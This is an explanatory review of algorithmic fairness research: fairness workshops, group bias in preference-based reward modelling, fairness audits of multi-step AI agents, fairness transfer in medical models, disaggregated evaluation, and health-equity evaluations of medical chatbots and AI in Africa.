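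Schrouff, Dieng and colleagues (2021) edited *Algorithmic Fairness through the Lens of Causality and Robustness (AFCR) 2021* for the 2021 workshop, whose theme added the question of whether a model that is fair on its training data stays fair on other data. Elliot Creager, David Madras and Richard Zemel had already discussed this at the first workshop, using software that detects toxic comments as their example. Dieng later took up the same question in medical studies.

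By 2022 the organisers were more cautious about causality. In their abstract for *Algorithmic Fairness through the Lens of Causality and Privacy* at NeurIPS, they acknowledged that causal approaches "rely heavily on assumptions" about how the data arose. They also noted that privacy law or ethical concerns may stop an organisation from recording people's race or sex. Without knowing an applicant's group, the bank in the loan example could not work out $U$.

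Dieng, Rateike and colleagues organised the 2023 workshop, *Algorithmic Fairness through the Lens of Time*. A loan that looks fair today may leave a borrower with a ruined credit record or a thriving business, and either outcome changes the data for the next decision. Joshua Loftus, another author of the counterfactual fairness paper, co-wrote two of the workshop's contributions.

In 2024 the organisers returned to the question of how to measure fairness. Researchers had designed most fairness metrics for models that classify people, where they can compare figures such as approval rates, but a chatbot's free text has no approval rate. *Algorithmic Fairness through the lens of Metrics and Evaluation*, the NeurIPS abstract for the workshop, also warns that a language model's bias towards particular tokens (the pieces of text it reads and writes) can distort a fairness test. For example, a model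 that tends to answer "A" in multiple-choice questions may look prejudiced or fair depending on the order of the options. The organisers also asked whether existing metrics comply with new regulation. They listed alignment among the possible topics in the call for papers, which Dieng (2024) posted as *[NeurIPS 2024 workshop] Call for Papers*. Rateike, Dieng and colleagues (2025) edited the proceedings, *Algorithmic Fairness Through the Lens of Metrics and Evaluation (AFME) 2024*.

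### Whose preferences train the model?

Alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people want, became the main theme of the next edition. Tang, Ganesh and colleagues (2026) held *Algorithmic Fairness Across Alignment Procedures and Agentic Systems* in April 2026, with 27 teams of authors on the programme. Dieng (2026) posted the call for papers, *[CFP] ICLR 2026 AFAA Workshop*, but the whole organising team signed it, so it is better evidence of the group's interests than of her own views. The team asked for work on topics including learning people's values and preferences, cultural differences in alignment, and fairness metrics for AI agents.

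Developers often align a language model by asking people which of two answers they prefer. They fit a reward model, which gives each answer a score, and then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. A common assumption is that a person prefers answer 1 to answer 2 with probability

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}},$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the scores. If everyone shares the same scores, this works well. If groups have different values, it can go wrong even when every rater answers honestly.

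Suppose a user asks whether to take a job abroad against their parents' wishes. Answer 1 stresses independence and answer 2 stresses family duty. Group A supplies 70% of the ratings and prefers answer 1 by one point. Group B supplies the other 30% and prefers answer 2 by ten points. By the formula, group A chooses answer 1 about 73% of the time and group B almost never does, so answer 1 wins 51% of all comparisons. A single reward model will therefore score answer 1 slightly higher, and a language model trained only to maximise that score will give it to both groups every time. Yet answer 1 is worse by 2.3 points when averaged over the raters ($0.7 \times 1 - 0.3 \times 10 = -2.3$).

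In practice, developers usually also penalise the model for moving too far from its original behaviour, so the effect is less extreme. The recruitment of raters matters as much as the mathematics, because Group B might be half of the model's users and still supply only 30% of the ratings.

If the developers knew which group each rater belonged to, they could estimate the two sets of scores separately and find that group B cares far more. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a review of methods for combining people's preferences, describes a similar result by Shirali and colleagues. Under certain conditions, the best single model maximises the average reward across types of user, but finding it may require information about the raters that is often missing. This resembles the privacy problem of the 2022 workshop. Maximising the average is also a moral choice, because it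 lets a small group with intense preferences outweigh a large one with mild preferences.

The review describes two ways to keep more of the disagreement. Distributional preference learning gives each answer a range of scores instead of one, so developers can see when people disagree about an answer. PAL learns what people's preferences have in common and then fits separate reward functions for individuals or subgroups. A model that adapts to each user avoids the forced choice in the example, but not when a single answer has to serve everyone, as in a public information service.

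AI can also stand in for human raters, which is cheaper but can bring the problem back. As Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, simulated raters imitate some people more accurately than others, so training may represent the others poorly. Their method collects a limited amount of real human feedback where it estimates the gain in welfare will be largest. In tests on four sets of role-play data, it improved predictions of people's preferences, including those of people absent from the training data. They proved that the method's choices are optimal given its own estimates of people's welfare, so it could still neglect someone whose welfare it estimates badly.

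### Fairness for agents that act in many steps

An AI agent carries out a task through a series of actions, so an auditor may have no single decision to check. Suppose a bank's agent handles loan applications in three stages: it reads the application, asks for missing documents and makes a recommendation. At each stage it keeps 95% of the good payers from group A and 90% of those from group B. An auditor who allows gaps of five points would pass every stage, but by the end 86% of group A's good payers remain and only 73% of group B's.

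The agent's actions also determine some of the evidence it uses. If it requests missing payslips for group A but leaves group B's files incomplete, its final recommendations may be unfair even if it treats identical files the same way. An auditor would have to examine how the files came to differ.

This is a promising use for causal methods, because a developer can observe both potential outcomes for an agent, which is impossible for a person. The developer can run the agent twice on the same application, changing only the name and keeping the random choices the same. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) reports a counterfactual test of 18 language models that score call-centre transcripts. Even the most consistent model, Claude 4 Sonnet, changed 5.4% of its verdicts. Larger models were generally more consistent, but accuracy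 was a poor predictor of consistency. GPT-4o was slightly more accurate than a small version of GPT-5 (83% against 81%) but changed its verdict more often (8.5% against 6.3%).

Those were single judgements by models that newer ones have since replaced. If an agent made ten judgements per case and each had an independent 5.4% chance of changing, at least one would change in 43% of cases. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, and many changes would not affect the result, so a developer would need to compare whole runs.

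Rerunning one case at a time also misses competition between people. An agent that books medical appointments may treat each request the same whatever the patient's name, but still give the last slots to patients whose requests arrive first, perhaps because they have better internet access. Silva notes that the original definition of counterfactual fairness was never meant to cover predictions that use several people's information at once. The developer of an agent that allocates something scarce needs a rule that covers everyone waiting for it.

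## Studies of fairness in medical AI and health in Africa

The 2021 workshop addressed whether a model that is fair on its training data stays fair on other data. Schrouff, Harris and colleagues tested this with two medical models in *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (2022). For both models, the pattern of fairness changed when the patient population changed. Dieng was the eleventh of 17 authors.

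### Does fairness carry over to a new hospital?

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model is trained on and the data it is used on. Schrouff and colleagues sort shifts by what changes. In a demographic shift, patients at a new hospital might be older. In a label shift, patients of the same age and sex have different illnesses, or doctors diagnose them differently. In a covariate shift, the model's inputs differ even for patients with the same age, sex and illness, perhaps because the hospital uses a different camera. A compound shift combines several of these.

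The type of shift determines which fairness results still hold. Suppose a model diagnoses an illness from photographs. If the illness merely becomes more common, the model's error rates for sick and healthy people in each group stay the same, and so do the gaps between groups. But the share of each group that it flags as ill will change. A new camera can change the error rates as well.

Comparing averages isn't enough to identify the type of shift. Suppose a skin condition affects 20% of patients over 60 and 5% of younger ones. If half of clinic A's patients and 80% of clinic B's are over 60, the condition affects 12.5% of patients at A and 17% at B. Only the patients' ages differ, but the gap looks like a label shift. The team's test therefore weights the patients so that both clinics have the same age mix, much as researchers reweight a trial's participants, before comparing the rates.

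In general, the team draws a diagram of which variables affect which. For each variable $U$, they then test whether

$$P(U \mid \text{pa}(U), S=0) = P(U \mid \text{pa}(U), S=1).$$

Here $S$ is 0 for the original setting and 1 for the new one, and $\text{pa}(U)$ are the direct causes of $U$ in the diagram. If this equation does not hold in the data, the change of setting affects $U$ directly, not only through those causes.

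The first model identifies skin conditions from photographs. The team trained it on 12,024 cases from two US states and tested it on 1,843 cases from Colombia, counting an answer as correct if the right condition was among the model's top three. The largest accuracy gap between age groups was 1.05 percentage points in the US test data and 12.86 points in the Colombian data.

The tests detected all three types of shift. The Colombian patients had a median age of 44, compared with 40 for the US patients. After weighting for age and sex, 3 of the 27 diagnostic categories still differed significantly in frequency. The images also differed between the two countries for patients with the same demographics and diagnosis. For example, older women with one type of skin growth had a median of five photographs in Colombia and three in the US, although only 18 of these cases were Colombian.

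The second model uses data from a patient's first 24 hours in intensive care to predict whether the stay will exceed three days. The team trained it on records from general units at a Boston hospital and tested it on the hospital's cardiac units. The largest accuracy gap between age groups was about 7 points in both types of unit, but the model did relatively badly for patients aged 45 to 64 in the general units and relatively well for them in the cardiac units.

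The team then adjusted the model's predictions to equalise error rates across age groups in the general units. The accuracy gap fell from 7 points to 0.8 there, but grew to 11.4 in the cardiac units. There was reason to expect that the fix might not carry over, because the tests had shown a compound shift in patients' demographics, existing illnesses and treatments. According to Schrouff and colleagues, a fairness fix made in one setting is guaranteed to work in another mostly when the shift is only demographic.

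The tests need data from the new hospital and depend on the diagram being correct. They may also miss a shift if there are too few patients. The records left out the reason for admission, which probably caused many of the differences between the units.

### When comparing scores misleads

These studies use disaggregated evaluation, which reports a model's performance separately for each group of people. In *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, Barocas, Krones and colleagues (2021) point out that an evaluation's design can influence its results. In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) show that the results are also difficult to interpret, even with an excellent model and representative data. Dieng is the seventh of that paper's 15 authors.

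Suppose a model estimates everyone's risk of a disease correctly and flags everyone at high risk. Two groups of 1,000 people differ only in how many are at high risk:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People at low risk (10% are ill) | 500 | 900 |
| People at high risk (60% are ill) | 500 | 100 |
| Share of ill people flagged | 86% | 40% |
| Share of healthy people flagged | 31% | 5% |
| Accuracy | 75% | 87% |

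The model misses most of the ill people in group B, yet it is more accurate for that group. It also treats people with the same risk identically. To find 86% of the ill people in group B, it would have to flag about three-quarters of that group's low-risk members but none of group A's.

Pfohl and colleagues recommend adding a controlled evaluation. The evaluator weights the whole population to match one group's mix of some characteristic, such as risk, and calculates the score again. The remaining difference for group $a$ is

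$$T_a = E[m \mid A = a] - M_a,$$

where $m$ is the score for one person and $M_a$ is the average score in the weighted population. If the evaluator weights everyone in the example to be 90% low-risk and 10% high-risk, accuracy is 87%, the same as in group B. $T_a$ is then zero, so the mix of risks explains the whole gap.

A gap can be harmful even when it has been explained. If a model is bad at assessing people with diabetes because its training data included too few of them, and diabetes is more common in group B, weighting by diabetes will explain the gap without fixing the model. Biased records are a worse problem. If doctors often miss the disease in group B, a model that reproduces their diagnoses can pass both kinds of evaluation, and, as with the city's arrest records, the data alone aren't enough to detect the problem.

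The team checked their theory on simulated data and US census data, but not on medical records. When they predicted whether people had public health insurance, adding race and ethnicity to the model improved predictions for nearly every group. The other recorded characteristics generally did not explain the differences in performance, though they explained more when the task was to predict income.

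### Testing medical chatbots

A chatbot's written answer may contain a stereotype or leave out something that matters to one group, and no error rate captures that. Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues (2024), in *A toolbox for surfacing health equity harms and biases*, therefore had people rate the answers. Dieng was the sixth of 30 authors. The team assembled EquityMedQA, seven sets of adversarial questions, meaning questions likely to provoke a bad answer:

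| Question set | Size | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| OMAQ | 182 | Open-ended questions, many with a prejudiced premise |
| EHAI | 300 | Health disparities in the US |
| FBRT-Manual | 150 | Human-written questions inspired by a chatbot's past failures |
| FBRT-LLM | 3,558 | Similar questions from a language model |
| TRINDS | 106 | Tropical and infectious diseases |
| CC-Manual | 123 pairs | Human-written pairs that differ in a patient's identity or circumstances |
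| CC-LLM | 200 pairs | Similar pairs from a language model |

The team put these questions, including 661 of the FBRT-LLM ones, to Google's medical model Med-PaLM 2. Physicians and experts in health equity checked the answers for six kinds of bias, including inaccuracy for some groups and failure to correct a prejudiced question. The equity experts reported bias in 12.6% of the answers, compared with 3.0% for a set of ordinary health questions. The questions were deliberately difficult, so the higher figure is a poor guide to how often ordinary users would encounter bias.

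Reported bias also varied with who did the rating. On a mixed set of 240 questions, physicians reported bias at a rate of 7.8% and equity experts at 22.0%. Members of the public reported it more often than either group. The team had no correct ratings to compare these with, but they found evidence that raters miss problems. When Med-PaLM 2 repeated a false belief about differences in skin thickness between black and white patients, only one of five physicians and one of five equity experts noticed.

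*Contextual Evaluation of Large Language Models for Classifying Tropical and Infectious Diseases* (Asiedu, Tomasev and colleagues, 2024) expanded the tropical disease set. Dieng was the fifth of 12 authors. Google's Gemini Ultra identified the correct disease in 61.5% of 52 cases in English but 46.0% in French.

Newer models have since replaced Med-PaLM 2 and Gemini Ultra, but later evaluations found similar problems. Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025), in *New Model, Old Risks?*, tested OpenAI's GPT-5 on 500 emergency cases, each with 32 different social or demographic labels. Its decisions varied with the labels at least as much as those of the older GPT-4o. According to *OpenAI releases new model with health focus* in Becker's Hospital Review, OpenAI reported that GPT-5 did considerably better than its predecessors on HealthBench, a general test of health answers, so better medical answers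 overall evidently don't guarantee more equal treatment.

Omar's team had earlier tested nine other models in the same way. The models recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often for some LGBTQIA+ patients as for other groups with the same clinical details, according to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*. In August 2026, HospiMedica International's *Study Reveals Persistent Race and Gender Bias in Medical AI Models* reported that two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, still reproduced racial and gender stereotypes when writing example cases. These models are no longer the newest either, so the latest ones may do better or worse.

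### Which groups matter in Africa?

All of these evaluations require someone to choose the groups. Early fairness research took many of its categories, such as race and gender, from American law. In *The Case for Globalizing Fairness* (2024), Mercy Asiedu of Google Research, Dieng and colleagues ask which categories matter for health care in Africa. Asiedu and Dieng contributed equally as lead authors. They and four colleagues had presented an earlier version of the proposal in a workshop paper, *Globalizing fairness attributes in machine learning* (2023).

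The team reviews existing research and uses it to propose a list of "axes of disparity", characteristics that may affect how well AI serves people. Some describe countries, including colonial history, national income and official language. Others describe individuals, including ethnicity, mother tongue, religion, skin tone, literacy and whether someone lives in a town or the countryside.

An imported list may not work because, for example, most Africans identify by nationality or ethnicity and not by race, as Asiedu and colleagues note. In a country where nearly everyone is black, comparing speakers of different languages might reveal far more than comparing black and white patients. Africa has more than 2,000 languages and 3,000 ethnic groups.

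A country's income affects medical AI largely through data. Most patient records in African countries are still on paper, and scanners are scarce and concentrated in cities, so developers have little local data to train or test a model on, especially from rural areas. Poorer countries also depend more on foreign funding, so researchers may study the problems funders care about instead of those that matter most locally.

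Colonial history is harder to define as a source of bias. It helped determine which language a country uses in its schools and hospitals, and the team argues that it still affects who has power over research. But everyone in Ghana shares the country's colonial history, so a developer can't compare Ghanaian patients with and without it. Comparing Ghana with another country would mix the effect of colonial history with the effects of income, disease patterns and many other factors. A developer could more easily test for some of its possible consequences, such as whether a model performs worse in French than in English. Asiedu and colleagues leave it to future work to determine how to use the axes in existing methods for reducing bias.

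### Experts and the public on colonialism

The team also asked people whether these axes mattered. A polling firm surveyed 672 members of the public in Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda and South Africa in November 2023. The researchers surveyed 57 experts in AI, health and policy and interviewed 30 of them according to the abstract, or 28 according to the methods section and the percentages.

The experts and the public gave very different answers about colonialism:

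| | Yes | Maybe | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts: does colonial history affect health AI in former colonies? | 57% | 7% | 36% |
| Public: is there any connection between AI and colonialism? | 9% | 36% | 55% |

Several experts described economic dependence on former colonial powers and feared that outsiders would exploit African data. Others said that colonial rulers had favoured certain ethnic groups, whose regions still have better education. One expected Nigeria and Kenya to adopt AI faster than Senegal and Ivory Coast because technology relies heavily on English. Gemini Ultra's lower score in French fits this view, though 52 cases are not much evidence. One sceptic blamed poor leadership and corruption, and another, in Ethiopia, pointed out that the country had never been a colony.

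The disagreement is probably smaller than it appears in the table, because the two questions differ. Someone could think that colonial history left African hospitals short of equipment, and so affects health AI, without seeing AI itself as connected to colonialism. The experts also had time to develop their answers in an interview, while the public chose from three options. Asiedu and colleagues suggest this as one explanation, along with the experts' greater exposure to debates about colonialism in global health.

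The answers about the other axes have the same problem. Between 52% and 90% of the experts thought each axis was very or extremely likely to make AI perform differently for some groups in Africa. They ranked literacy and education, national income, language, rural or urban location, and race highest. Most of the public expected no difference, but they had been asked how AI would perform for them personally. A graduate in Nairobi could, without contradiction, expect a tool to work well for graduates and badly for people who can't read.

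### The Nteasee study

*Nteasee* (Asiedu, Haykel and colleagues, 2024) reports more of the public's answers and a larger set of interviews. Its title means "to understand" in Twi, a Ghanaian language. Dieng shares first authorship with Asiedu and Iskandar Haykel. The paper appeared at the FAccT conference on fairness in June 2025.

Both papers use the same survey. They name the same polling firm and month, and report the same number of respondents in total and by country, age and gender. Their survey results therefore don't independently confirm each other. The interviews probably overlap too, because both papers give the same demographic figures for 50 experts.

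The public was generally optimistic. About three-quarters said they would likely trust a health intervention that used AI, and 98% saw at least some benefit for their country. But 47% were at least moderately concerned about AI in health, and 66% believed that AI would empower rich countries at Africa's expense. That belief is close to what several experts meant by colonialism, so many people may share the worry without calling it colonialism.

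The survey also included a small experiment in which half the respondents, chosen at random, read about an international organisation, HealthMax, that was collecting health data to build AI tools. The others read about a local one, HealthMax Afrique. The local name raised positive ratings by about 5% on average, and 46% of those who read it had high privacy concerns, compared with 56% for the international name. Ratings for exploitation and colonialism did not differ significantly. The experiment tested only reactions to a name in an imaginary case, so it can't show whether people would trust a real local organisation more.

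The 50 experts, who lived in Africa and elsewhere, were more cautious. In interviews of 90 to 120 minutes, many traced mistrust of AI to colonial history, poor transparency and a lack of accountability. They wanted developers to involve local communities from the start, and many called for data to be stored in Africa. They also saw opportunities, such as relieving health workers of administrative tasks.

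Clinicians among the experts also considered an imported tool for reading medical scans. It was less accurate for African Americans, needed patients' past records and was trained on scans from a different machine. Nine clinicians worried most about the lower accuracy for African Americans, and four about missing records. They were generally least worried about the different machine. They may be underestimating that risk, because the skin model's fairness changed so much in Colombia, where the images differed even for comparable patients. A tool's lower accuracy for African Americans may also stem from conditions in American health care, so it doesn't reliably predict how the tool would perform in Kenya or Ghana.

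### People the survey could not reach

Respondents had to have finished high school, read complex English "very well" and know something about AI. About 70% had a university degree, and 87% were under 40. Nteasee gives a margin of error of 3 to 4 points for the whole sample, but this covers only chance variation, not the effect of leaving out people who could not take part.

The experts expected AI to work worst for people with little education, speakers of minority languages and rural residents, but the survey used only English and largely excluded people with little education. Both papers acknowledge these limits and propose spoken interviews in local languages. None of the five countries is mainly French-speaking, so the survey also provides little evidence about Senegal or Ivory Coast.

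The experts are not a representative sample either. The Nteasee team recruited through their own networks, social media and AI groups, and chose 50 of the 445 people who volunteered. This is a sensible way to collect a range of concerns and explanations, but it can't show how common they are among African experts. Google funded the study, and all of its authors are or were Google employees. The survey was blinded, which reduces the risk that respondents gave answers to please the company.

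Both studies record what people believe about AI rather than how well it works for them. Researchers have since measured performance along one of the proposed axes, language. *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (2026) compares 56 models on medical tasks in 12 languages, including Swahili, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu. It reports significant gaps between languages, particularly for those with little digital text. All the tasks are written, so they don't show how well a spoken assistant would serve someone who cannot read.
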